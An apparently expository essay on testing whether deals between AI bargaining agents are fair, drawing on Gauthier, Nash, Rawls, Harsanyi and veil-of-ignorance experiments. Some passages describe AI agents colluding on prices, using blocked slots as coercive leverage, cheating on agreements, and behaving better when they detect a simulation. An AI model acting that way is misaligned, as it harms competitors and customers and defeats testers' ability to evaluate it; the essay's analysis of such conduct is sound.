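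Some invented figures show why. Suppose a master gets 50 a year from slavery after spending 20 on guards, and the slave gets 5. If they agree to do without the guards and split the 20 equally, the master gets 60 and the slave 15. But suppose the slave could earn 30 by working alone. The guards prevented that, so 15 was a good offer. Once the guards are gone, the former slave loses 15 a year by keeping the bargain.

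Gauthier concludes that rational people won't keep a bargain that made sense only because of coercion that has since ended. He adds that people known to keep any deal that improves on being coerced give others a reason to coerce them before bargaining. He therefore thinks it is rational to be disposed to keep only deals that start from a position the proviso allows.

The first of these arguments works only if the coercion has ended. If the master can rehire the guards tomorrow, the former slave's alternative is still 5, and the bargain is worth keeping. Such bargains can last for generations, especially if people come to believe that the masters have a right to be served. A can go back to blocking slots in any week, so Option 4 might be quite stable, and C's client would have to object that the deal was unfair rather than that it wouldn't last. If the depot began cancelling bookings left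 unused for ten minutes, C's client could get 10 without a deal again. C would have good reason to leave a deal that gave its client 5, and Gauthier's prediction would probably come true within a week.

### What a tester can observe

The easiest evidence to find is the reservation price an agent may state while bargaining, which is the worst offer it says it would accept. But C might say it can't go below 25 and later accept 12. The limit in the client's instructions is better evidence, though the client may have guessed what it would get without a deal, or set a low limit to close quickly.

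Logs of outside options are harder to fake. They might include quotes from another depot, offers the agent turned down, and the slots that were free at the time. The timing of these events matters most. Suppose C's client was getting 10 until Tuesday, A booked forty slots on Wednesday and left them empty, and talks opened on Thursday. A tester then has good evidence that A caused the fall from 10 to 2, and can put the figure back to 10. The tester needs the depot's logs for this, because C's own log would show only that it couldn't find a slot. It's safer to measure the no-agreement point on a date before any agent had reason to expect talks.

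The best evidence is what happens when talks fail. At a depot that divides its slots every week, some weeks will end without a deal, and the tester can average what each client got in them. Talks may fail more often when slots are scarce, which would pull that average down. Because the agents are software, the tester can also copy them into a simulated depot and prevent an agreement there. Repeating this many times would show whether A then only loads its own vans or also books empty slots. An agent that can tell it is in a simulation may behave better there than at the real depot.

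Tacit agreements involve no negotiation, so there is no breakdown of talks to define what each party has without a deal. For the GPT-4 pricing agents that Fish and colleagues studied, the natural no-agreement point is the competitive price. With the reminder about undercutting, each firm earned 6.3 more per round than it would have at that price. If the alternative was a price war, the firms would have earned less without their arrangement and so gained more from it. The agents' worries about price wars don't show how much one would have cost.

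A tester without good logs can't get the starting point from a language model, because the model would have no way of knowing whether C's client would get 10 or 2 without a deal. *MOREBENCH* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, includes 30 scenarios that test whether models can reason in Gauthier's framework and another 30 for Scanlon's. Each scenario is a short written dilemma, so a high score shows only that a model can reason from the facts it receives.

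If the evidence doesn't settle which of two no-agreement points is right, the tester can measure gains from both. Options 1, 2 and 3 leave all three clients better off whether C's client starts from 10 or from 2, so they pass whichever figure is right. Option 4 passes only if C's client starts from 2, and a tester who approves it on that basis also accepts that A may use blocked slots as a bargaining tool.

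## Testing for mutual advantage

Once the tester has determined what each party would have without a deal, the mutual-advantage test takes three steps. The tester checks that each party gains, then that rational bargainers would reach the same split, and finally that the parties will keep the deal. The figures below use 10 a week as each client's no-agreement point. They leave out D because D's loss under Option 2 doesn't count at any step.

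### Does each party gain?

The tester subtracts each client's no-agreement payoff from its payoff under the deal, and every result has to be positive.

| | A's gain | B's gain | C's gain | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 80 | 30 | 2 | 4,800 |
| Option 2 | 40 | 35 | 20 | 28,000 |
| Option 3 | 26 | 26 | 24 | 16,224 |

Option 4 fails this test because C's client would lose 5. The other three options pass, so the test gives no basis for choosing between them. An agent instructed to accept anything above 10 is in effect applying only this test, so C could end up with Option 1.

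With three or more parties, the tester also has to check whether a smaller group could do better on its own. Suppose A and B could share slots between themselves and get 55 and 46. Both would do better than under Option 2, so C could hardly count on getting its 30. Game theorists say that a deal is in the core if no party or group of parties could do better on its own. At the depot, no timetable works unless all three agents accept it, so A and B can't make a separate deal.

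### Is the split one that rational bargainers would reach?

The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that rational bargainers would settle on the option with the largest Nash product, which is the parties' gains multiplied together. Option 2 has by far the largest, at 28,000. Option 1 has the largest total, but its product is lower because C gains only 2. Measuring C's payoffs in units a tenth the size would multiply all three products by ten and leave their order unchanged, so the tester doesn't need to compare one client's units with another's.

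One of Nash's two arguments for his formula starts from conditions that a reasonable solution should meet. Binmore (1988), in *Social Contract II*, gives a version for two bargainers with three conditions. Both must gain, the units used to measure gains must not matter, and removing options that the bargainers did not choose must leave their choice unchanged (the independence of irrelevant alternatives). The only formulas that meet all three are versions of the Nash product in which each gain is raised to an exponent that represents that party's bargaining power. The exponents are equal if the parties' situations are otherwise alike. In some models, bargaining power comes from patience, so a client that loses little by waiting has more of it. At the depot, A's client would need about three and a half times the bargaining power of each of the others for Option 1 to have the largest product.

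Nash's other argument uses the game in which two players claim shares of a pot of money. Claims of 99 and 1 are stable if both players know that the pot holds exactly 100, but Nash made its size slightly uncertain. Whichever player raises a claim by 1 then adds the same risk of exceeding the pot and getting nothing. The player claiming 1 would double her payoff by taking that risk, while the player claiming 99 would add about 1% to his. So she raises her claim and he lowers his until both claim about 50, which is also the split with the largest product of the two payoffs.

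Gauthier's rule starts from what each party could have claimed. A party's claim is the most it could get from a deal that leaves nobody else below the no-agreement point. A's client can claim 90, but it can't claim the 120 of Option 4, because C's client would fall below 10. The claims of B's and C's clients are 45 and 34. The relative concession is then:

relative concession = (largest possible gain − actual gain) / largest possible gain

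Under Option 1, C's client gives up 22 of a possible 24, or 0.92.

| | A | B | C | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Option 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Option 3 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.68 |

Gauthier argued that a rational bargainer cannot expect an equally rational one to concede a larger share than it would concede itself. The parties should therefore pick the option whose largest relative concession is smallest, a rule he called minimax relative concession. This rule also selects Option 2.

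If A's threat to block slots had cut C's no-agreement point to 2, Option 2 would still come first on both formulas, though only narrowly on Gauthier's (0.64, against 0.69 for Option 1). Option 4, where C's client would now gain 3, would score poorly on both.

### Where the two formulas part

Suppose there is also a deal that gives C's client 90 and the other two clients 11 each. Nobody expects A and B to accept it, and its Nash product is only 80, so Option 2 still has the largest product. But C's client can now claim a gain of 80, which raises its concession under Option 2 to 0.75. The largest concession under Option 3 is 0.70, also C's, so Gauthier's rule switches to Option 3 because of a deal that nobody chooses.

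Defenders of Nash see this as a fault. A defender of Gauthier could reply that the extra deal shows how much C's client stood to gain from cooperating, and that a bargainer who could have gained more has more to complain about. In 1975 the economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky had proposed a rule that matches Gauthier's when there are only two parties. They defended it with a different condition, that if the possibilities improve for one party, whatever the other demands, that party should not end up with less.

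Choosing the deal with the largest Nash product can break this condition. Suppose two clients start from 0 and can choose payoffs of 100 and 0, 0 and 100, or 75 and 75, or take turns among these deals. The Nash product is largest at 75 each. A new route then makes 100 and 70 possible. For any payoff to the first client, the second can now get at least as much as before. But the Nash product is now largest at 100 and 70, so the second client gets 5 less than before. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, both clients would rise to about 77.

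Binmore sees no reason to think that the second client's bargaining position has improved. He treats the Nash product as a prediction, to be judged only on its accuracy. He doesn't claim any ethical merit for it, because ethical judgements require comparing different people's units of utility, and Nash's conditions rule that out. He also thinks Gauthier's opening claims don't affect the outcome, because once the parties start to concede, they are in effect playing Nash's game with the pot.

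The split depends on the procedure the bargainers follow. In 1984 the economist Hervé Moulin designed a game that leads to the Kalai-Smorodinsky split. Each player bids a probability, and the higher bidder proposes a deal. If the other player accepts, a referee holds a lottery that delivers the deal with the probability the proposer bid and otherwise leaves both with nothing extra. If the other player refuses, she makes a counter-proposal on the same terms, and a second refusal ends the game with no deal. Binmore finds these rules artificial. He asks where the referee came from and why the players obey him.

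Those are good objections when two people are haggling, but they have less force for software agents, because a trading platform can easily refuse any message that breaks its rules. *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems* (Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn, 2014) describes a two-player mechanism that leads to the Nash split if the players can't revise their claims and to the Kalai-Smorodinsky split if they can always revise them. So a tester who finds that the two formulas give different splits should look at the platform's rules before deciding which one describes what rational bargainers would have done there.

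Nalebuff (2019), in *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, shows that Nash's conditions lead to different answers depending on whether the parties think of their gains over having no deal or their sacrifices from an ideal. He measures each gain as a share of the party's largest possible gain. A solution that is the same from both perspectives has to lie between the split that maximizes the sum of these shares and the split that makes them equal. His result is for two parties, but it suggests a similar check for the depot's three clients. Their shares add up to 1.94 under Option 1, 2.33 under Option 2 and 2.07 under Option 3. The smallest share under Option 2, 0.50, is also larger than the smallest share under either of the other options, so the choice of Option 2 doesn't depend much on the formula.

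A spreadsheet is better for this arithmetic than a language model asked to reason as Gauthier would. The models tested on *MOREBENCH* in 2025 scored 56.7% on average for reasoning in his framework, and about 65% for utilitarian and Kantian reasoning. The weakest scored 27.3% and the strongest 72.2%. Newer models may well do better, but they would still need the payoffs.

### Will the parties keep the deal?

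In *Leviathan*, Hobbes replies to the Fool, a character who thinks it reasonable to make agreements and just as reasonable to break them whenever that is to one's advantage. Uzan-Milofsky (2006), in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, describes Hobbes's answer as political, because Hobbes relied on a powerful sovereign to enforce agreements. Gauthier wanted a moral answer, under which people would keep their agreements without a sovereign.

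He compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever gives it the best outcome, given what the others are doing. A constrained maximiser keeps a cooperative deal if it expects its partners to keep it too, and otherwise pursues its own interest. The straightforward maximiser does better when nobody can tell the two apart, because it can cheat partners who cooperate, but when everyone's disposition is visible, others exclude it from deals and the constrained maximiser does better.

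Gauthier thought real people are somewhere between these cases, able to judge one another's dispositions better than by guesswork but not with certainty. Esmaeili (2021), in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained*, sets out his calculation for this case. A party scores 1 if it cheats a partner who keeps the deal and 0 if it keeps the deal and the partner cheats. It scores u2 if both keep the deal and u1 if neither does, with u2 larger than u1. Three probabilities matter:

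- r is the chance that a randomly chosen partner is a constrained maximiser.
- p is the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate.
- q is the chance that a constrained maximiser fails to recognise a straightforward one that does recognise it, and so gets cheated.

Either type can expect u1 by default. A constrained maximiser meets another one and cooperates with probability rp, which adds u2 − u1. With probability (1 − r)q it gets cheated and loses u1. A straightforward maximiser finds someone to cheat with probability rq, which adds 1 − u1. The expected scores are therefore:

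constrained: u1 + rp(u2 − u1) − (1 − r)qu1

straightforward: u1 + rq(1 − u1)

The constrained score is higher when rp(u2 − u1) is larger than rq(1 − u1) + (1 − r)qu1. Dividing both sides by rq(u2 − u1) gives Gauthier's condition:

p/q > (1 − u1)/(u2 − u1) + (1 − r)u1/(r(u2 − u1))

The first term on the right is the gain from cheating divided by the gain from cooperating. The second is the loss from meeting cheats, which grows as cheats become more common. Suppose u2 is 2/3, u1 is 1/3 and half the population is constrained. The first term is then 2 and the second is 1, so p must be more than three times q. If constrained maximisers recognise each other 90% of the time, cheats must fool them less than 30% of the time. Keeping one's word is harder to justify when fewer others do. If only one partner in ten is constrained, p must be more than 11 times q, so cheats must fool the same agents less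 than about 8% of the time.

The same formula shows how the split affects whether a deal lasts. Suppose A's client would get 100 by cheating while the others keep to the timetable, B's would get 60 and C's would get 40. Each would get 0 if it kept to the timetable and the others cheated. When r is 1/2, the threshold is the difference between a client's best and worst payoffs, divided by its gain from the deal.

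| Threshold for p/q | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 1.25 | 2.0 | 20 |
| Option 2 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Option 3 | 3.8 | 2.3 | 1.7 |

The payoffs from cheating are invented, and Gauthier's formula is for two parties at a time, so the table is only a rough guide. Still, C's threshold of 20 under Option 1 reflects a real feature of the deal, which is that C's client gains 2 if everyone keeps it and loses 10 if the others cheat. C's agent would be foolish to keep the deal unless it was very good at spotting cheats. Under Option 2 the highest threshold is 2.5. A is the most tempted to cheat under that option because it gave up the most to reach the deal.

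Gauthier's own reason for expecting fair terms is slightly different. He distinguished narrowly compliant people, who cooperate only when the terms are nearly fair and efficient, from broadly compliant people, who cooperate whenever they do at all better than they would with no cooperation. If others know that someone is broadly compliant, they will offer that person a deal barely worth having. C is broadly compliant because it was instructed to take anything above 10. Gauthier called only narrowly compliant people constrained maximisers. By that standard, C should have turned down Option 1, provided the other agents had learned to expect such refusals.

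The values of p, q and r are hard to find for people, but a tester can estimate them for software agents. The tester could pair each agent with partners of known disposition, and count how often the agent cooperates with reliable partners and how often it fails to detect a cheat. The estimates would hold only for those partners, since a new model might be better at deceiving the agent.

### Why keep a promise that costs you?

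Binmore thinks this approach is indefensible. He accepts that people could gain by binding themselves in advance, but argues that announcing a commitment isn't the same as making one. Without a way to enforce commitments, rational people will keep an agreement only if each of them does best by keeping it as long as the others do. Game theorists call such an agreement an equilibrium. Mutual cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma is not an equilibrium, because each player does better by cheating.

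Uzan-Milofsky objects that when self-interest and mutual advantage conflict, people will naturally follow self-interest, and calculating which disposition benefits them most won't change that. She also thinks Gauthier's account of rationality assumes his conclusion, because bargainers who already pursue mutual advantage have in effect accepted impartial constraints on what they may do.

Her first objection is weaker for AI agents. A company that deploys an agent can choose its disposition beforehand, through training or instructions, so the agent doesn't need to talk itself out of a temptation. Gauthier's condition then fits the company's choice quite well, since the company wants to know which disposition will earn more over many deals. But Binmore's objection remains, because the company might change the instructions once the other agents have come to trust them.

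From 1993, Gauthier no longer defended the 1986 version of his theory, though he remained a contractarian. According to Uzan-Milofsky, he made three main changes in the 1990s. He came to think that the prisoner's dilemma was the wrong starting point and that the theory had to solve an assurance game, in which each party does best by cooperating if it can count on the others to cooperate. He set aside utility maximisation and replaced the bargainers with people deliberating together. He also gave more attention to Hobbes's account of law and public reason. If the depot is an assurance game, the payoff from cheating matters much less, and the tester should ask what each agent knows about the others' intentions.

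Gauthier later went further, arguing in *Achieving Pareto-Optimality* (2013) that rational agents cooperate to bring about an agreed Pareto-efficient outcome instead of each looking for the best reply to what the others do. A social contract sets the terms of this cooperation. *The Gauthier Contract* (2017) argues that even this revised contract is too far from real circumstances to give people much practical guidance, using civic defection as its example.

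For testing agents, the 1986 version seems more useful. An agent rewarded in training for its client's payoff may well cheat when cheating raises that payoff, even if Gauthier is right that a rational agent wouldn't. With the 1986 version, the tester can at least predict when this is likely.

### Programs that can read one another

In *Artificial Morality* (1992), the philosopher Peter Danielson treated Gauthier's idea as a programming problem. His agents were short programs that could examine one another's dispositions before playing a prisoner's dilemma. One of them, the conditional cooperator, was close to Gauthier's constrained maximiser and cooperated with any agent that would cooperate with it. Danielson found that another agent, the reciprocal cooperator, could do better. It cooperates only when the other agent's cooperation depends on its own, so it defects against any agent that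 would cooperate regardless.

The scores from the earlier example, 2/3 for mutual cooperation and 1/3 for mutual cheating, show the difference. Suppose each agent meets a reciprocal cooperator, a conditional cooperator, a straightforward maximiser and an unconditional cooperator once. The reciprocal cooperator scores 2.67 in total, the conditional cooperator 2.33, the straightforward maximiser 2 and the unconditional cooperator 1.33. Without the unconditional cooperator, the first two tie, so the reciprocal cooperator's whole advantage over the conditional cooperator comes from cheating an agent that never cheats.

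One defence of this is that unconditional cooperators also help straightforward maximisers survive. But an agent could be unconditionally cooperative because its client is honest or couldn't afford a better one. Danielson's results give a self-interested principal reason to prefer an agent that exploits such clients to one that treats them fairly. This counts against Gauthier's hope of deriving fair dealing from self-interest.

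If two agents each run the other's program to find out what it will do, neither ever finishes. Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) avoids this by having each player submit a program that can read the text of the other's instead of running it. One such program cooperates only if the other's text is identical to its own, and otherwise cheats. If both players submit it, they cooperate, and neither can do better by submitting something else, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even in a single round. But the cooperation fails if the two texts differ by even one space.

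*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Bárász, Christiano, Fallenstein and colleagues, describes programs that cooperate if they can find a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate. Two such programs cooperate with each other even if their code differs, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. A more prudent version defects against programs that always cooperate, much as Danielson's reciprocal cooperator does.

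Program equilibrium provides the mechanism Binmore requires, as long as nobody can replace their program after the others have read it. It doesn't determine how to split the gains. Tennenholtz showed that programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure on its own, so at the depot they could hold the parties to Option 1 as firmly as to Option 2. Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, uses programs to share gains more evenly in a game where the two players prefer different outcomes. Each program supplies a random bit, and the two bits together determine whose preferred outcome both will play. Agents at the depot could take turns in a similar way, though Istrate warns that his proposal has the same problems as program equilibrium.

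Most current agents run on large language models, and reading a model's weights doesn't show what it will do next week. For such agents, the tester still has to estimate p and q. But the deal can be a short program. If the depot's booking system carried out the agreed timetable and refused other bookings, no agent could cheat on it, and the agents wouldn't need to trust each other. Enforcement by the booking system is closer to Hobbes's solution than to Gauthier's.

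### A simulated sovereign

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) also tested Hobbes's solution with a language model, though an old one. In *Artificial Leviathan*, they put nine GPT-3.5 agents in a simulated world with scarce food. Each agent started with 2 units of food and 10 of land and ate 1 unit of food a day. Once a day it could farm, trade, rob another agent or give something away. Farming yielded a random amount of food that depended on how much land the agent had.

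An agent facing a robber could resist or concede. If it resisted, its chance of winning depended on the two agents' strength. If it conceded, the robber became its permanent superior, could take its food or land, and was expected to protect it from other robbers. If the superior later conceded to another agent, its subordinates also came under that agent.

In all four runs with the basic settings, every agent ended up under a single superior, which Dai and colleagues compare to Hobbes's sovereign. In the run they describe in detail, this happened on day 21. Across 85 runs, most of them with altered settings, behaviour changed sharply once a sovereign had emerged.

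| Share of all actions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery attempts | 39.1% | 3.7% |
| Resisted robberies | 31.2% | 1.0% |
| Farming | 47.7% | 73.7% |
| Trade offers | 13.2% | 22.8% |

Much of this outcome was built into the rules and instructions. Subordinates could not refuse a superior who robbed them, so resistance was bound to fall as more agents conceded. The instructions told agents that robbing subordinates would not raise their standing, and that they should concede only after losing to the same robber many times. The instructions also mentioned superiors and punishment before any agent had a superior. Dai and colleagues say their agents reproduce the structure of Hobbes's argument but not the psychology he described.

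Memory had the clearest effect. Agents normally remembered their last 30 events. With a memory of only one day, they forgot their defeats and went on fighting, taking more than 90 days on average to reach a single sovereign and in some runs never reaching one. Changing how aggressive or covetous the instructions made them had little effect.

The simulation gives little evidence of whether agents will keep a deal, because the software enforced every concession and made it permanent. The reported measures also don't include how often superiors protected their subordinates, which was the only thing the weaker agents got in return. A concession might pass the bare check that each party gains, since the loser of ten fights does better by giving up. But that check takes what the loser has left after the robber's attacks as the no-agreement point, and Gauthier's proviso would rule out that starting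 point.

Later simulations have mostly addressed other questions. *AgentSociety* (Piao et al., 2025) used more than ten thousand agents to study political polarisation and universal basic income. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) is closer to the depot. Its agents shared a resource, such as a lake full of fish, that would run out if they took too much. No rule forced them to keep promises, and all but the strongest models of the time failed to make the resource last.

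## Testing from behind a veil of ignorance

Both formulas for splitting the gains let a client profit from its position. Gauthier's rule gives A's client more than C's partly because A's client could have claimed a gain of 80 and C's only 24. The veil test removes this advantage, because the chooser doesn't know whose payoff they will get.

The parties in Rawls's original position know general facts about economics, psychology and how societies work. As Neuman (2026) explains in *Justice After Identity*, they do not know their class, race, gender, talents, generation or religion, or what they think makes a life good. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* adds that they don't know anyone else's circumstances either. At the depot, the chooser would see the whole payoff table and know that vans can block a shop door, but would not know which column was theirs. This veil is thinner than Rawls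 intended, because his parties also don't know the particular circumstances of their society.

Nobody behind the veil can tailor a principle to suit themselves, so Rawls held that whatever principles the parties agree on are fair. He called this pure procedural justice and compared it with gambling. If people place a series of fair bets, the money each holds at the end is fairly theirs, and we have no separate standard for checking the amounts. Dividing a cake is different, because we know beforehand that equal slices are fair. Rawls noted that the gamblers must actually place the bets, because nobody can claim money from someone who merely would have lost. An imagined choice behind the veil has the same weakness as any hypothetical agreement, but a platform can have AI agents actually make the choice by keeping them ignorant of their roles until they have settled the terms.

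### Maximin or the average

The economist John Harsanyi also used a chooser who doesn't know their identity, but he reached a different answer from Rawls, who argued for maximin. If the chooser has an equal chance of becoming each person and maximises expected utility, they will pick the arrangement with the highest average utility.

| | Average of A, B, C | Lowest of A, B, C | Average with D | Lowest with D |
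|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 47.3 | 12 | 40.5 | 12 |
| Option 2 | 41.7 | 30 | 32.5 | 5 |
| Option 3 | 35.3 | 34 | 31.5 | 20 |
| Option 4 | 46.7 | 5 | 40.0 | 5 |

Option 1 is best by average and Option 3 is best by maximin, whether or not the chooser could turn out to be D. So the tester can't settle the answer just by hiding people's identities, and also has to decide how the chooser deals with risk. Option 4 ranks close behind Option 1 by average, even though C's client would do better with no deal. Behind the veil, the no-agreement point is treated as another option to compare, and it doesn't guarantee anyone at least what they would get without a deal.

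Harsanyi argues first that a chooser with no reason to expect one position more than another should treat them as equally likely. Counting each position equally also looks like a good way to be impartial. Maximin, by contrast, gives strange advice in ordinary life. Harsanyi imagined someone choosing between a dull, badly paid job in New York, where they live, and a much better one in Chicago. The flight to Chicago carries a tiny risk of a fatal crash, so under maximin they should stay in New York. At the depot, moving from Option 2 to Option 3 raises the lowest client payoff by 4 but lowers the combined payoff of A's and B's clients by 23.

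Rawls agreed that maximin is a poor rule for most choices under uncertainty. He thought it suited the original position because the parties there have no basis for estimating probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum they can secure, and face some outcomes they could hardly accept. They also choose once, for life, and must be able to keep the agreement if they turn out to be the worst off. This argument reflects his objection to utilitarianism, that a gain to one person doesn't make up for a severe loss to another.

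A depot timetable meets these conditions only sometimes. The chooser knows the payoffs and the number of positions, and for a large company, getting too few loading slots in a week is only a nuisance. If C's client is a small firm that will close unless it gets 25 slots a week, Rawls's reasons apply much more strongly.

Harsanyi's chooser can be cautious too, because expected utility allows for people who value a gain less the more they already have. If the payoffs are money and the chooser values every doubling equally, they will pick Option 2, because its payoffs of 50, 45 and 30 have the largest product of any option. *Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) explains that the sum, the product and maximin belong to one family of formulas, which differ in how strongly they count inequality against an option. The option chosen behind the veil therefore depends on the tester's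 assumption about risk, which the tester ought to report.

### Institutions, market rules and single sales

Rawls meant his principles for the "basic structure" of society, the main institutions that distribute rights and opportunities. He concluded that the parties would choose equal basic liberties for all. They would allow social and economic inequalities only if these were attached to positions open to everyone under fair equality of opportunity and worked to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. According to *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, philosophers dispute which institutions belong to the basic structure. Some include only institutions that can use legal coercion, which leaves out private companies. Others decide by how profoundly an institution affects people.

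A single sale falls far outside the basic structure on either view, and the veil test handles it badly. Suppose a bicycle is worth 60 to its seller and 100 to a buyer. Any price between the two yields a total gain of 40, so a chooser who might be either person and maximizes the average gain is indifferent among those prices. A chooser who follows maximin always wants 80. Yet a buyer whose agent gets the bicycle for 70 hasn't obviously wronged the seller, who was free to wait for another offer.

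The rules under which the agents bargain are a better subject for the test. A protocol that many platforms share determines who may make the first offer, whether agents can revise their claims and what they have to disclose. It affects everyone who trades under it and is hard to leave once other traders have adopted it. Few of these rules qualify if the test requires legal coercion, but a protocol that covered most of a country's trade might qualify if profound effects are enough. The depot is an intermediate case, because a standing rule for dividing slots matters a great deal to a client with no other depot nearby but very little to a client with five.

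Whether people's positions change also matters. If the three clients took turns in the three positions under Option 1, and each slot were worth the same to all of them, every client would average 47.3 a week. The worst-off client over three weeks would then do better than under Option 3, so maximin and the average would agree. A company whose agents both buy and sell thousands of times is roughly in this situation, and has good reason to accept market rules with a high average. Shoppers who face pricing agents are always buyers, so the case for looking at the worst-off position is much stronger for them.

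Gabriel expects choosers behind the veil to pick different principles for a personal assistant, a company's consumer service and a system that helps run schools or hospitals, just as we hold individuals and states to different principles. Some principles might cover every kind of AI system. He thinks the choosers would want AI to be safe, would forbid actions that benefit nobody, and would probably want opportunities for human control. More tentatively, he suggests that they might oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose.

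### What people choose behind a veil

The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer ran the thought experiment as a real experiment with 34 groups of five university students. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) describes their procedure. The students ranked four principles for distributing income: raise the lowest income, raise the average, raise the average while guaranteeing a minimum, or raise the average while capping inequality. In each round they then chose a principle, were randomly assigned to one of five income classes, and received a dollar for every $10,000 of income. They knew the chance of landing in each class, which ranged from 5% to 50%.

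Known probabilities suit Harsanyi's chooser better than Rawls's, but Frohlich and his colleagues found support among the students for hybrid principles that combine a guaranteed minimum with a higher average. At the depot, a guaranteed minimum of 20 a week would rule out Options 1 and 4 and select Option 2 if only the three clients count. If D counts as well, only Option 3 gives everyone 20. Other studies have come closer to Harsanyi. Moore and colleagues cite one by Bruner in which people choosing between distributions preferred the highest total to the best outcome for the worst-off.

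*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known veil-of-ignorance experiments about AI, with 2,508 participants across five online studies. Each participant belonged to a group of four that harvested trees from fields of unequal density, and chose the principle an AI assistant would follow when helping the group. The assistant could help the players who started with the poorest fields, or it could collect as many trees as possible, which in practice meant helping the players with the best fields. Some participants chose before learning which field they had, and a control group chose afterwards.

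People behind the veil chose to help the worst-off more often in four of the five studies. The odds ratio compares the odds of that choice in the two groups, so a value of 1 would mean the veil made no difference.

| Study | Participants | What was different | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | 2.6 |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game with an avatar | 2.2 |
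| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | Labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" replaced the descriptions | No significant effect |

The two larger studies give the better estimate, and Weidinger and colleagues preregistered both. The figure of 9.3 from study 1 is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 37.6. Study 5 might show that people need a principle in words before the veil affects their choice, as Weidinger and colleagues suggest, but it had so few participants that it could easily have missed an effect as large as the one in study 2.

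The researchers then gave each participant a new field at random and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. This tests Rawls's idea that people will stand by a choice made behind the veil once they know who they are. In study 2, among participants whose new field gave them a selfish reason to switch, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst-off stood by that choice, against 30% in the control group. Among those who had chosen to collect the most trees and then landed in a poor field, only 29% of the veil group and 33% of the control group kept their principle. This is fairly good evidence that people find the prioritarian rule easier to live with, though a second round with no money at stake is a mild test of commitment.

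Fairness seems to have mattered more than caution. In study 1, whether participants mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil. Their attitudes to risk accounted for about 7%, and their political views for even less. The 51% figure probably overstates the difference, because participants explained their choices afterwards, and anyone who has just chosen to help the disadvantaged will naturally call that choice fair. Still, Rawls's parties choose out of self-interest alone, so the participants reached something like his conclusion for different reasons.

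The experiment also offered only two principles and no guaranteed minimum. PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023) quotes the researchers as saying the harvesting scenario was very specific. They hoped to see whether the results replicate across more regions and cultures, since earlier veil studies had taken place in India, Sweden and the United States. They recruited only UK residents for their first three studies.

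### Running the test with agents

A tester can have the agents negotiate the timetable three times, rotating roles so that each agent represents each client once, and check whether an agent that proposes Option 1 on behalf of A's client still supports it on behalf of C's. This resembles the second round in Weidinger and colleagues' studies, and it's easier with software because the tester can erase an agent's memory between rounds. But an agent instructed to accept anything above 10 will accept Option 1 from every position, so the tester should ask each agent which option it would choose, not just which it would accept.

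Hiding the roles comes closer to Rawls. The platform shows the agents a table with unnamed columns and tells each agent which client it represents only after they have settled the terms. The information can leak, since an agent that has its client's order history may recognise its column. The larger problem is that if each agent maximises its expected payoff and the columns are equally likely, all three will want Option 1, which has the highest average, 47.3. People behind a veil seem to keep a concern for fairness, but an agent that cares only about its client's payoff has none, so hiding the roles from such agents produces Harsanyi's answer almost automatically.

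The three agents would have nothing to negotiate about either, since their interests are identical behind the veil. Rawls made the same point about his own parties, saying that we can view their agreement as the choice of one person selected at random. So the simplest way to run the test may be to give a single model the table and ask it to choose for every position. If the tester tells the model that each column is equally likely and that it should maximise its expected payoff, a spreadsheet could calculate the answer instead. If the tester tells it only that it doesn't know which column it will get, the answer depends on the attitude to risk the model picked up in training.

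So the tester can't leave the choice between maximin and the average to the agents. It would be better to ask the clients, before they know how the slots will be allocated, what minimum they would want guaranteed and how much of the average they would give up for it. If that isn't practical, the tester can apply both rules and report both results. Option 2 doesn't win under either rule, so a tester who wants it has to defend a guaranteed minimum or a moderate degree of caution.

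### A chooser with no position of its own

Language models might seem ideal for reasoning behind the veil because they have no personal circumstances to set aside. A rich person who tries it still has a lifetime's experience of being rich. Neuman points out that a model has no class, race, family or childhood, and loses nothing when taxes rise. It has learned from descriptions of many lives without living any of them. Rawls sought impartiality by removing identity, while Neuman suggests that a model might approach it by accumulating identities, in what he calls a "view from everywhere".

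Neuman also gives strong reasons for doubt. The text models learn from over-represents English speakers, the educated and the well connected, and often describes marginalised groups through outsiders. Developers then train the models further to sound fair and inclusive. When a model recommends helping the worst-off, we can't tell from the wording whether it is applying Rawls's principle, maximising expected welfare, averaging the opinions in its training text, or repeating the kind of answer its trainers rewarded.

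He proposes to separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. A researcher could ask the same question with no role assigned, with an assigned identity, behind a veil, and behind a veil with equal chances stated. Using invented groups such as the "Orins" and the "Belans" would show whether a model responds to the facts of a case or to familiar labels. The researcher could also make a historically dominant group the worst off, and compare models before and after the training that shapes how they respond. The draft's abstract mentions data from such comparisons, but the draft contains none, so the view from everywhere is still a hypothesis.

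*NormCoRe* starts from Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment and replicates it with groups of AI agents, so that researchers can compare the models' choices with the students'. Moore and colleagues asked people and language models, without a veil, which of three health proposals was the best compromise between three groups. People strongly preferred the option with the largest product to the one with the largest sum. The models' judgements differed from people's in important ways, but the models tested, including GPT-4, are now old.

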